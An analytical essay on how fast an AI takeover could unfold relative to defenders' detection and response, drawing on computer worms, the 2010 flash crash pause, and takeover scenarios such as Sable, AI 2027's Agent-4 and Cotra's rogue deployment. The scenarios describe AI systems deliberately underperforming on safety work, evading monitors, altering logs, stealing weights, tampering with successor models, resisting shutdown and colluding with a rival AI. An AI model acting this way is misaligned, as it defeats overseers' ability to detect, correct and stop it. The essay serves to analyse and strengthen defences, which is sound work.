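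People responded quickly by human standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's messages. Conditions for blocking were ideal, because the messages were easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. But the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable computer by the time the first sites acted, so the filters relieved the congestion but didn't limit the spread.

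Code Red, a worm that preceded Slammer, opened a connection to each target and waited for a reply. It spent most of its time waiting, so a faster processor would have helped it little. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, which it could send without waiting for an answer, and this made it spread about a hundred times as fast. Its next limit was the capacity of the network, which its own traffic filled within about three minutes. An AI planning a takeover might also save more time by avoiding a slow step than by thinking faster between steps.

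In *Internet Quarantine*, published the same year, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated worms like Code Red to find out how fast defenders would have to be. They tested two kinds of containment. *Blacklisting* blocks messages from computers known to be infected. *Content filtering* blocks any message that contains the worm's code, wherever it comes from. In the first simulations, every computer on the internet took part in containment. Containment counted as fully effective if, in 95 per cent of outbreaks, it held the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable computers after a day.

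For a worm that tries ten addresses a second, blacklisting had to begin within 20 minutes of each infection. Early in an outbreak, an infected computer trying $r$ random addresses a second, among $N$ vulnerable machines, finds its next victim after an average of

$$\frac{2^{32}}{rN} = \frac{2^{32}}{10 \times 360{,}000} \approx 1{,}190 \text{ seconds}$$

because there are $2^{32}$ possible addresses. This is almost exactly 20 minutes. Defenders who block each computer faster than that stop it before it infects another. If they are slower, the number of infections keeps growing.

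Content filtering could start as late as two hours after the first infection, because recognising the worm once is enough to block every copy. Defenders lose this advantage if the attacker keeps changing methods. A worm that rewrote its code for every victim would make content filtering no better than blacklisting.

Doubling a worm's speed roughly halves these times. Against a worm that scans 1,000 addresses a second, content filtering had to begin within two minutes. By the formula above, that worm's infections double every 8.3 seconds, about as fast as Slammer's did, so the human response to Slammer was perhaps 30 times too slow.

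Fast filtering didn't contain the worm when some networks didn't take part. Filters at the 100 best-connected network operators covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks. But even when the filters started in less than a second, a worm trying 100 addresses a second still reached 18 per cent of vulnerable computers through the few unblocked paths. Defenders of AI systems would have a similar problem if most companies could suspend an agent in seconds but a few would let it keep running.

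Worms show how fast an attack can be when it repeats one step on thousands of similar machines. A takeover would need many different steps, some of them outside computers, and holding 75,000 database servers for ten minutes gives nobody lasting power. A takeover plan would be more like a worm if hidden preparation had already completed every step except seizing machines. Some proposed worms would prepare in this way by choosing their first targets in advance. Defenders can prepare too. Microsoft released a patch months before Slammer, and anyone who had installed it was safe from the worm.

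### Faster defenders

Defenders can use fast AI too. Suppose they need 40 days to notice and respond, and spend 24 of those days on thinking, such as reading logs and comparing responses. If both sides think ten times as fast, the attacker's plan takes 33 days instead of 60, and the defenders need 18.4 days instead of 40. The defenders then finish in time, whereas they would have been seven days late if only the attacker had sped up.

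When both sides think very fast, the outcome depends on the delays that faster thinking can't shorten. In this example, those delays total 30 days for the attacker and 16 for the defenders, so the defenders win. If votes, court orders and deliveries took the defenders 35 days instead, they would lose to a very fast attacker however fast their own AI was. Granting authority in advance therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets faster, because it removes some of these delays.

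Defenders can also slow the attacker down. *Internet Quarantine* describes a proposal to limit how often each computer may contact machines it has not contacted before. If every computer had this limit, worms would spread up to ten times more slowly, with little effect on ordinary traffic. The limit slows a worm even before anyone has detected it, although infections still grow exponentially.

A takeover plan might face similar limits, such as a compulsory wait before large payments or rentals of computing power. In the 60-day plan against defenders who need 40 days, five added days of waiting mean the attacker must think more than six times as fast to finish first, up from three times. With ten added days, no speed is enough. The wait helps defenders only if it falls on the critical path and the AI can't start it during the hidden stage.

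### The five-second pause

Financial markets have an automatic response that acted within seconds and appears to have worked. Shortly before the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about European debt, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 contracts whose value follows the US stock index, worth about \$4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, recounts from the official investigation that the firm's program sold at a rate set by recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and then tried to sell them. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m. New York time, they traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others but kept only about 200. The price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in about four and a half minutes.

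At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers detected that the next trades would push the price outside a preset range, and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but none could go through. The market then reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had been. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let traders supply the missing orders.

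CME Group had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened that afternoon without it. But the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *The Five-Second Pause*, also concludes that the pause worked. An advisory committee agreed, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though it warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

The pause didn't require anyone to know what had caused the fall. It applied to everyone in that market at once, and a false alarm would have delayed traders by only five seconds.

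Automatic shutdowns by separate firms did much less good in the market for individual shares. Many trading programs switched themselves off when prices moved too far, and staff elsewhere pressed stop buttons. According to MacKenzie, this withdrew so many orders that trading in some shares practically ceased. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from about \$40 to one cent. Each firm acted sensibly to protect itself, but together they removed the buyers the market needed. If AI companies and network operators all disconnected from one another during an attack, they might similarly cut off services that responders relied on.

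### The limits of automatic defence

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the defence blocks. Sites could filter the port Slammer used with little harm because few people used it. Analysts who studied the outbreak thought that if the worm had spread through ordinary web traffic, filtering could have done more damage than the worm.

Requiring a person to approve each response doesn't help much if the person has only seconds. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery shot down an allied Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the US policy group ARI, argues that such operators have only nominal control, because people under time pressure tend to trust the machine. It proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to attack people or vehicles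 and the attack. Systems that shoot down incoming projectiles would be exempt, since some must react in milliseconds.

The five-second figure comes partly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers need at least three seconds to become even minimally aware of their surroundings, and their understanding improves up to about seven seconds. These studies only weakly support a similar limit in AI security, because an engineer needs longer to judge whether an agent's actions are part of its task than a driver needs to notice a braking lorry. OpenAI allows its staff 30 minutes for this reason.

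Attackers can also manipulate automatic systems. MacKenzie describes *spoofing*, in which a trader buys shares and then places many more orders to buy at slightly lower prices. Other programs treat these orders as a sign of high demand and buy too, which pushes up the price. The spoofer then cancels the orders and sells the shares. An AI could similarly trigger automatic defences. If it could make healthy computers look infected, for example, a blacklist would disconnect them, perhaps including the machines defenders needed most.

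The most serious weakness is that the defenders' AI may share the attacker's faults. Code Red spread easily partly because so many computers ran the same software. If an attacking AI and the system guarding against it are copies of one model, or learned from similar data, they may share blind spots or even misaligned goals. Speed then makes things worse, because the faulty defender can act before people notice. A fixed rule like the exchange's price range doesn't have this problem, since it only compares numbers, but it can respond only to what somebody thought to measure.

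Relying on a defensive AI can still be reasonable if a shared fault is unlikely enough. Suppose that people alone would stop half of all plans in time, and that a sound AI system would stop 95 per cent but one that shared the attacker's fault would stop none. The AI system would do better than people if the chance of a shared fault was below about 47 per cent. If that chance was 20 per cent, the AI system alone would stop 76 per cent of plans, and the AI system and people working separately would stop 88 per cent. They would not be working separately if the people saw only the alerts that the AI system passed on.

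## How long the visible stage lasts in published scenarios

Detailed stories of AI takeover use invented durations, as the plans in the earlier examples did, and the durations vary widely. The stories show what each writer expects to go wrong. In some, the defenders have no time to respond, and in others they have months or years and don't use them. The stories are not evidence of how long a real takeover would last, since a writer can make each step take as long as the plot needs.

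### A strike without warning

The best-known story of a sudden strike is in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In it, an AI far more capable than people gets access to the internet, orders molecules from commercial laboratories, and pays or persuades somebody who doesn't know its purpose to combine them. The result is a microscopic factory that builds tiny machines, which copy themselves, spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky thinks losing to such an AI would be at least as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

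If the deaths are the first thing anyone could recognise as hostile, the visible path $V$ is about a second, and no defender could respond in time. But earlier steps in the plan leave evidence, including a laboratory's record of the order and the memory of whoever mixed the ingredients. If laboratories could recognise a dangerous order, the visible stage would begin with the order, and $V$ would include the time the machines need to multiply and spread around the world. The essay doesn't say how long that would take.

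Yudkowsky would probably reply that a capable enough AI would choose a route that nobody checks. He offers the story as a lower bound on what such a system could do, so blocking this route wouldn't reassure him. He also stresses that people have to get things right on the "first critical try", because nobody would be left to learn from a failure. This makes response times hard to estimate, because defenders can't rehearse against an AI more capable than any they have met.

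### A plague with the wrong culprit

Yudkowsky told a much slower story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company called Galvanic tests its new AI, Sable, by running it overnight on math problems. Within an hour, Sable's way of reasoning has changed so much that the company's monitors no longer reliably detect thoughts of escape.

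After Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, copies of Sable begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, set up an unmonitored copy, and substitute a model of their own design for a smaller one that Galvanic is about to release. For at least five months, they quietly earn money, recruit helpers and sabotage rival AI projects. Then a virus that Sable designed escapes from a research institute in San Francisco. The police arrest a researcher there, and records show that the AI model he was using had warned him against the work.

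Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. Sable becomes superintelligent three years after leaving the laboratory, or roughly two and a half years after the virus escapes. Everybody can see the harm throughout those years, but nobody recognises that an AI is behind it, so the detection time $D$ never ends.

An earlier step might have exposed the plan. AI in Context, which retold the story as a video, published notes titled *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They quote a passage from the book in which Sable's copies "break into Galvanic" to replace the smaller model. Sable alters the logs to hide this. If a record had survived somewhere Sable couldn't reach, investigators could have recognised the break-in as hostile, and $V$ would have been nearly three years.

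Sable's reasoning is easier to monitor in the video than in the book, because it is in words, as with most current models, rather than in long lists of numbers that people can't read.

Yudkowsky and Soares present only the humans' defeat in the book's story as a prediction, not its slow pace. On the book's website, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* explains that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" because readers would find a faster one less plausible. They think Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence straight away, with no plague and no three-year wait.

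### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Humans lose in one of its two endings, called the "race" ending.

By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research. It is also supposed to help make its successor safe, but it secretly does some of this work badly. An older model finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, as though it had been failing on purpose. Tools that look for particular thoughts inside Agent-4 also suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover, although these tools sometimes raise false alarms.

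OpenBrain's safety researchers write a memo, and in October somebody leaks it to the press. The researchers ask a committee of company and government representatives to stop using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, and some quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. In November Agent-4 finishes its successor, Agent-5, which it has designed to serve Agent-4's interests. December is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. In mid-2030 the AI sets off biological weapons that have already infected almost everyone, and most people die within hours.

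The length of the visible stage depends on which events one counts.

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the sabotage, September 2027 | Last real chance to regain control, December 2027 | 3 to 4 months |
| Discovery of the sabotage, September 2027 | Strike, mid-2030 | almost 3 years |
| Setting off the weapons, mid-2030 | Death of most people | hours |

A takeover succeeds when humans can no longer take power back, so the first row is the right measure of $V$. The defenders had longer than the few hours that the ending alone might suggest. The researchers recognised the danger within weeks, and the committee was voting on it by October. If two of the six members in the majority had voted the other way, OpenBrain would have had about two months to switch Agent-4 off before the last real chance passed.

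Switching off Agent-4 might still have been difficult, because it ran the company's cybersecurity. But in the story's other ending, which starts from the same point, humans stay in control.

The committee's majority had some reason not to pause. The evidence was circumstantial, and DeepCent was only two months behind, so a three-week pause would have used up about a third of OpenBrain's lead. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario based on the same story, two American rivals are just one month behind OpenBrain, so the same pause would use up about two thirds of its lead.

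Agent-4 finishes its successor within about two months of being discovered. A slower system would give people more time, but the committee has already made its decision, and the signs that might have changed its mind are gone. The extra time would help only if somebody found new evidence or reopened the question.

### A rogue deployment inside an AI company

In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion for METR, described another route to takeover and explained it at length in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It begins with a *rogue deployment*, a group of AI agents running on an AI company's own computers that no human started or knows about. The group might number from 100 to 10,000, few enough to use only a small share of the company's computing power.

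In the next stages of Cotra's argument, the company is handing its research over to AI as fast as it can and training new models every few weeks. The rogue agents try to recruit each new model, or tamper with its training so that it is loyal to them. They also weaken the systems that might expose them. Eventually they control how the company develops AI. By then, governments and armed forces depend on the company's models, so the agents can seize power outside the company too.

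Cotra told Patel that if agents can't already set up a lasting, hidden deployment, they are quite likely to be able to within six months (by February 2027, counting from August 2026) unless the company's security improves dramatically. Some readers took this as a prediction of a takeover within six months, but it covers only the first stage. Cotra gives no date for the later stages and is very unsure when AI will overtake human experts across the board.

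The visible stage might begin on the first day of this plan. Rogue agents need processors, and the company keeps records of what its processors are doing. If it could match every running program to an employee who had authorised it, it could spot any program that nobody had authorised. $V$ would then cover everything from the first rogue agent to the seizure of power, probably many months. But perhaps nobody would look closely enough. Ordinary AI agents already make so many strange mistakes that people might not suspect sabotage when they see another.

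Cotra agrees that a slower plan would give people more chances to notice, but adds that "it's not obvious that it gets caught if it takes twice as long". Suppose a rogue deployment has a 60 per cent chance of staying hidden for the year it needs. If the hazard of discovery is constant, the pace matters a great deal, because a two-year plan would have a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden and a six-month plan a 77 per cent chance. But the hazard falls if each new model the agents recruit makes them harder to find. If it were half as high in the second year, the two-year plan would have a 46 per cent chance. Cotra's doubt is reasonable if rogue agents improve at hiding faster than companies improve at finding them.

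Late discovery could also lengthen the response time $R$. Patel compares slowing down AI development after rogue systems have spread to "trying to get rid of mosquitoes in Florida". A company that found 100 rogue agents in the first week might be able to stop them all. If their numbers had grown for a year, the company couldn't be sure it had found them all, and it might no longer trust the tools it used to search.

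The four stories compare as follows.

| Story | First step people could have recognised | Time left from then | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-second strike | The deaths, unless laboratories can recognise the order | About a second | Nothing |
| Sable | The break-in at Galvanic, if a record survives | Nearly 3 years | Blame a researcher |
| Agent-4 | Sabotage of safety research | 3 to 4 months | Vote to carry on |
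| Rogue deployment | Agents that nobody authorised | Not given, but probably many months | Fail to notice |

The same-second strike is the only one of the four scenarios in which people lose because $V$ is so short. Sable and the rogue agents win because $D$ is so long, and Agent-4 wins because people recognise the danger and don't stop it. Yet readers could describe all four as showing that AI would move too fast for humans.

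### Factories and supply chains

Critics of sudden-strike stories often point out that an AI's processors need electricity, and that keeping it on takes engineers, fuel, spare parts and thousands of companies that depend on one another. If everybody died tomorrow, power grids would fail within days, and an AI that relied on them would stop working soon afterwards. On this view, an AI would first have to build an economy that can run without people, which would be harder than killing them, take years and be difficult to hide.

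Yudkowsky's microscopic machines would need no supply chain, because they would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from chemical elements in the air. The argument then depends on how quickly an AI could invent them. In the book, a superintelligence develops the first version in about a week of rapid experiments. Sceptics expect a year or more, because even a brilliant designer has to build and test its designs. Nobody has built such machines, so there is little evidence for either estimate.

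A second reply doesn't depend on new technology. Suppose an AI has a few processors running on off-grid solar panels, and two robots that can repair each other. After a catastrophe, it could collect more processors and panels from abandoned buildings. Solar panels last about 30 years, and hundreds of millions of usable processors exist. Rebuilding an industry that can make new chips would be very slow, but no people would be left to interfere.

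This changes when the slow work happens. If an AI needs working factories before it can strike, defenders may have years to respond while it builds them. If it can strike first, it can build them after the takeover has succeeded, and the building adds nothing to $V$. Striking first would be a large risk, though, since a single fault that its robots couldn't repair might end the AI. A cautious AI would probably build first if it could.

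The third reply is that the AI wouldn't have to hide the factories it needs, because people would build them willingly. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 persuades the American armed forces that China is developing terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case to Beijing about the United States. Both countries set up special economic zones where the AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI go there for the high pay. By the end of 2028 the zones are openly making a million robots a month, and few people see a reason to object.

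The story's dates for this may still be too early. If output doubled every six months after 2028, the zones would make about 60 million more robots by mid-2030. The world has more than three billion workers, so to meet the story's dates, each robot would have to do the work of many people, or production would have to grow even faster. For comparison, *AI 2027* estimates that the zones' economy would double in about a year without outside trade, and somewhat faster because it can trade.

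If the critics are right and the AI isn't ready to strike until 2035, people would live five years longer but get no more warning, because the factories would look as useful in 2034 as they did in 2029. In the story, people would also have lost control years before the strike. The logistics objection is therefore a good argument that most takeover plans would take years in total, but a weaker one that the visible stage would last for years. The length of that stage depends on whether anybody could tell the AI's factories from ordinary ones.

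The objection does suggest that defenders can set conditions, because an AI that needs people to build its factories also needs their permission. They could insist, for example, that human engineers be able to cut the power to any site and run essential services by hand. Defenders could check whether these conditions were met without knowing what the AI intended.

### When no step looks hostile

In some scenarios there is no hostile step to recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares sketch one in *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on their book's website. AI improves gradually and takes over more and more of the economy. It often does things that nobody quite intended, but people work around the problems. Then "on some Tuesday that starts out like any other", AI systems become able to push humans aside if they act together.

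In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, Yampolskiy describes an AI that deliberately delays its takeover. Because it doesn't age, it might spend decades earning trust while people come to rely on it for energy, finance, security and government decisions. By the time it acted openly, people would hardly be able to resist.

If companies replace their models every few months, an AI with a 30-year plan would need dozens of successors to share its goals. Yampolskiy's AI would therefore have to tamper with its successors while it waited, as Agent-4 does, and each attempt would be a hostile step that somebody might notice. The Tuesday scenario doesn't have this weakness, because no AI needs a plan before that day.

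Comparing $V$ with $D + R$ works badly for the Tuesday scenario, because there is no hostile step before the Tuesday from which to measure either side. Measured from the Tuesday itself, $V$ may be close to zero, but that leaves out the earlier years in which people could have kept more control.

Those years matter because dependence can lengthen the response. Suppose a country would need 7 days to recognise a hostile plan and, at first, 14 days to stop it. As AI takes over more of the work, stopping it gets harder, and the response time grows by half every year:

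$$R(t) = 14 \times 1.5^{\,t} \text{ days}$$

where $t$ is the number of years from now. Against a plan with a visible path of 60 days, the country could respond in time for a little over three years. After that, $D + R$ is more than 60 days, and the same plan would succeed. The country has gone from safe to unsafe without an attack, and no detector of hostile behaviour would have raised an alarm.

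Defenders could watch for this by measuring $R$ directly. An electricity company could test once a year how long its staff take to restore full service with the AI switched off. An increase from two days to two weeks would be a reason to act, whether or not any AI means harm. But the test costs money, and a company whose AI has never caused problems may find it hard to justify.

### When stopping the AI costs too much

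Defenders may be able to stop an AI in time and still decide against it because stopping it would do too much harm. Sable's plague is an extreme case. People fight it with copies of the smaller model that Sable secretly designed, and every suitable processor in the world is running them. The model needs about an hour to analyse one patient's genome and propose a treatment. At that rate, a million processors could propose treatments for 168 million people in a week. Switching the model off for a week to investigate a suspicion would make that many people wait.

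In *AI 2027*, officials consult the AI system Agent-5 for hours every day. Losing it would feel like working without a laptop and "being abandoned by your best friend". Switching it off would take minutes, but getting the officials to agree might be impossible.

Unlike the harm from a false alarm, this harm occurs even if defenders are right. Better evidence makes it easier to accept but doesn't reduce it. An alternative system would reduce it. If hospitals could switch to a model that another company had built independently, patients would lose a day of treatment instead of a week. The alternative has to be ready beforehand and free of whatever is wrong with the first model.

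### When the attacker is much stronger

Extra time also helps defenders less as the gap in ability grows. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves, and a grandmaster would still lose with a week for every move. *The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that Stockfish switches to another plan when its opponent blocks one. It argues that an AI with almost any goal would likewise treat an attempt to switch it off as an obstacle to get around.

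In Sandia's terms, the chance of stopping an attack is the chance of interrupting it multiplied by the chance that the interruption works. If an interruption has a 1 per cent chance of working, raising the chance of interruption from 50 to 100 per cent raises the chance of stopping the attack only from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Defenders in that position need more strength, and more warning helps only if they can use it to become stronger.

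However, an AI isn't necessarily that strong when its plan begins. In December 2027, Agent-5 thinks it could plausibly launch a coup but holds back, because people could probably still "pull the plug". By late 2029, everybody knows the AIs would overpower them. Between those dates, the chance that a response would work falls from fairly good to almost nothing. A response in the autumn of 2027 would have come before the plan was finished and while the AI was still weak enough to stop.

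Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives "AI superpowers" to only one side. Buterin argues that if defenders had them too, a biological attack would be far from certain to succeed. Such a defense would require AI loyal to the defenders. In AI 2027, people have a second superhuman system, built by DeepCent, but it secretly makes a deal with Agent-5 against them.
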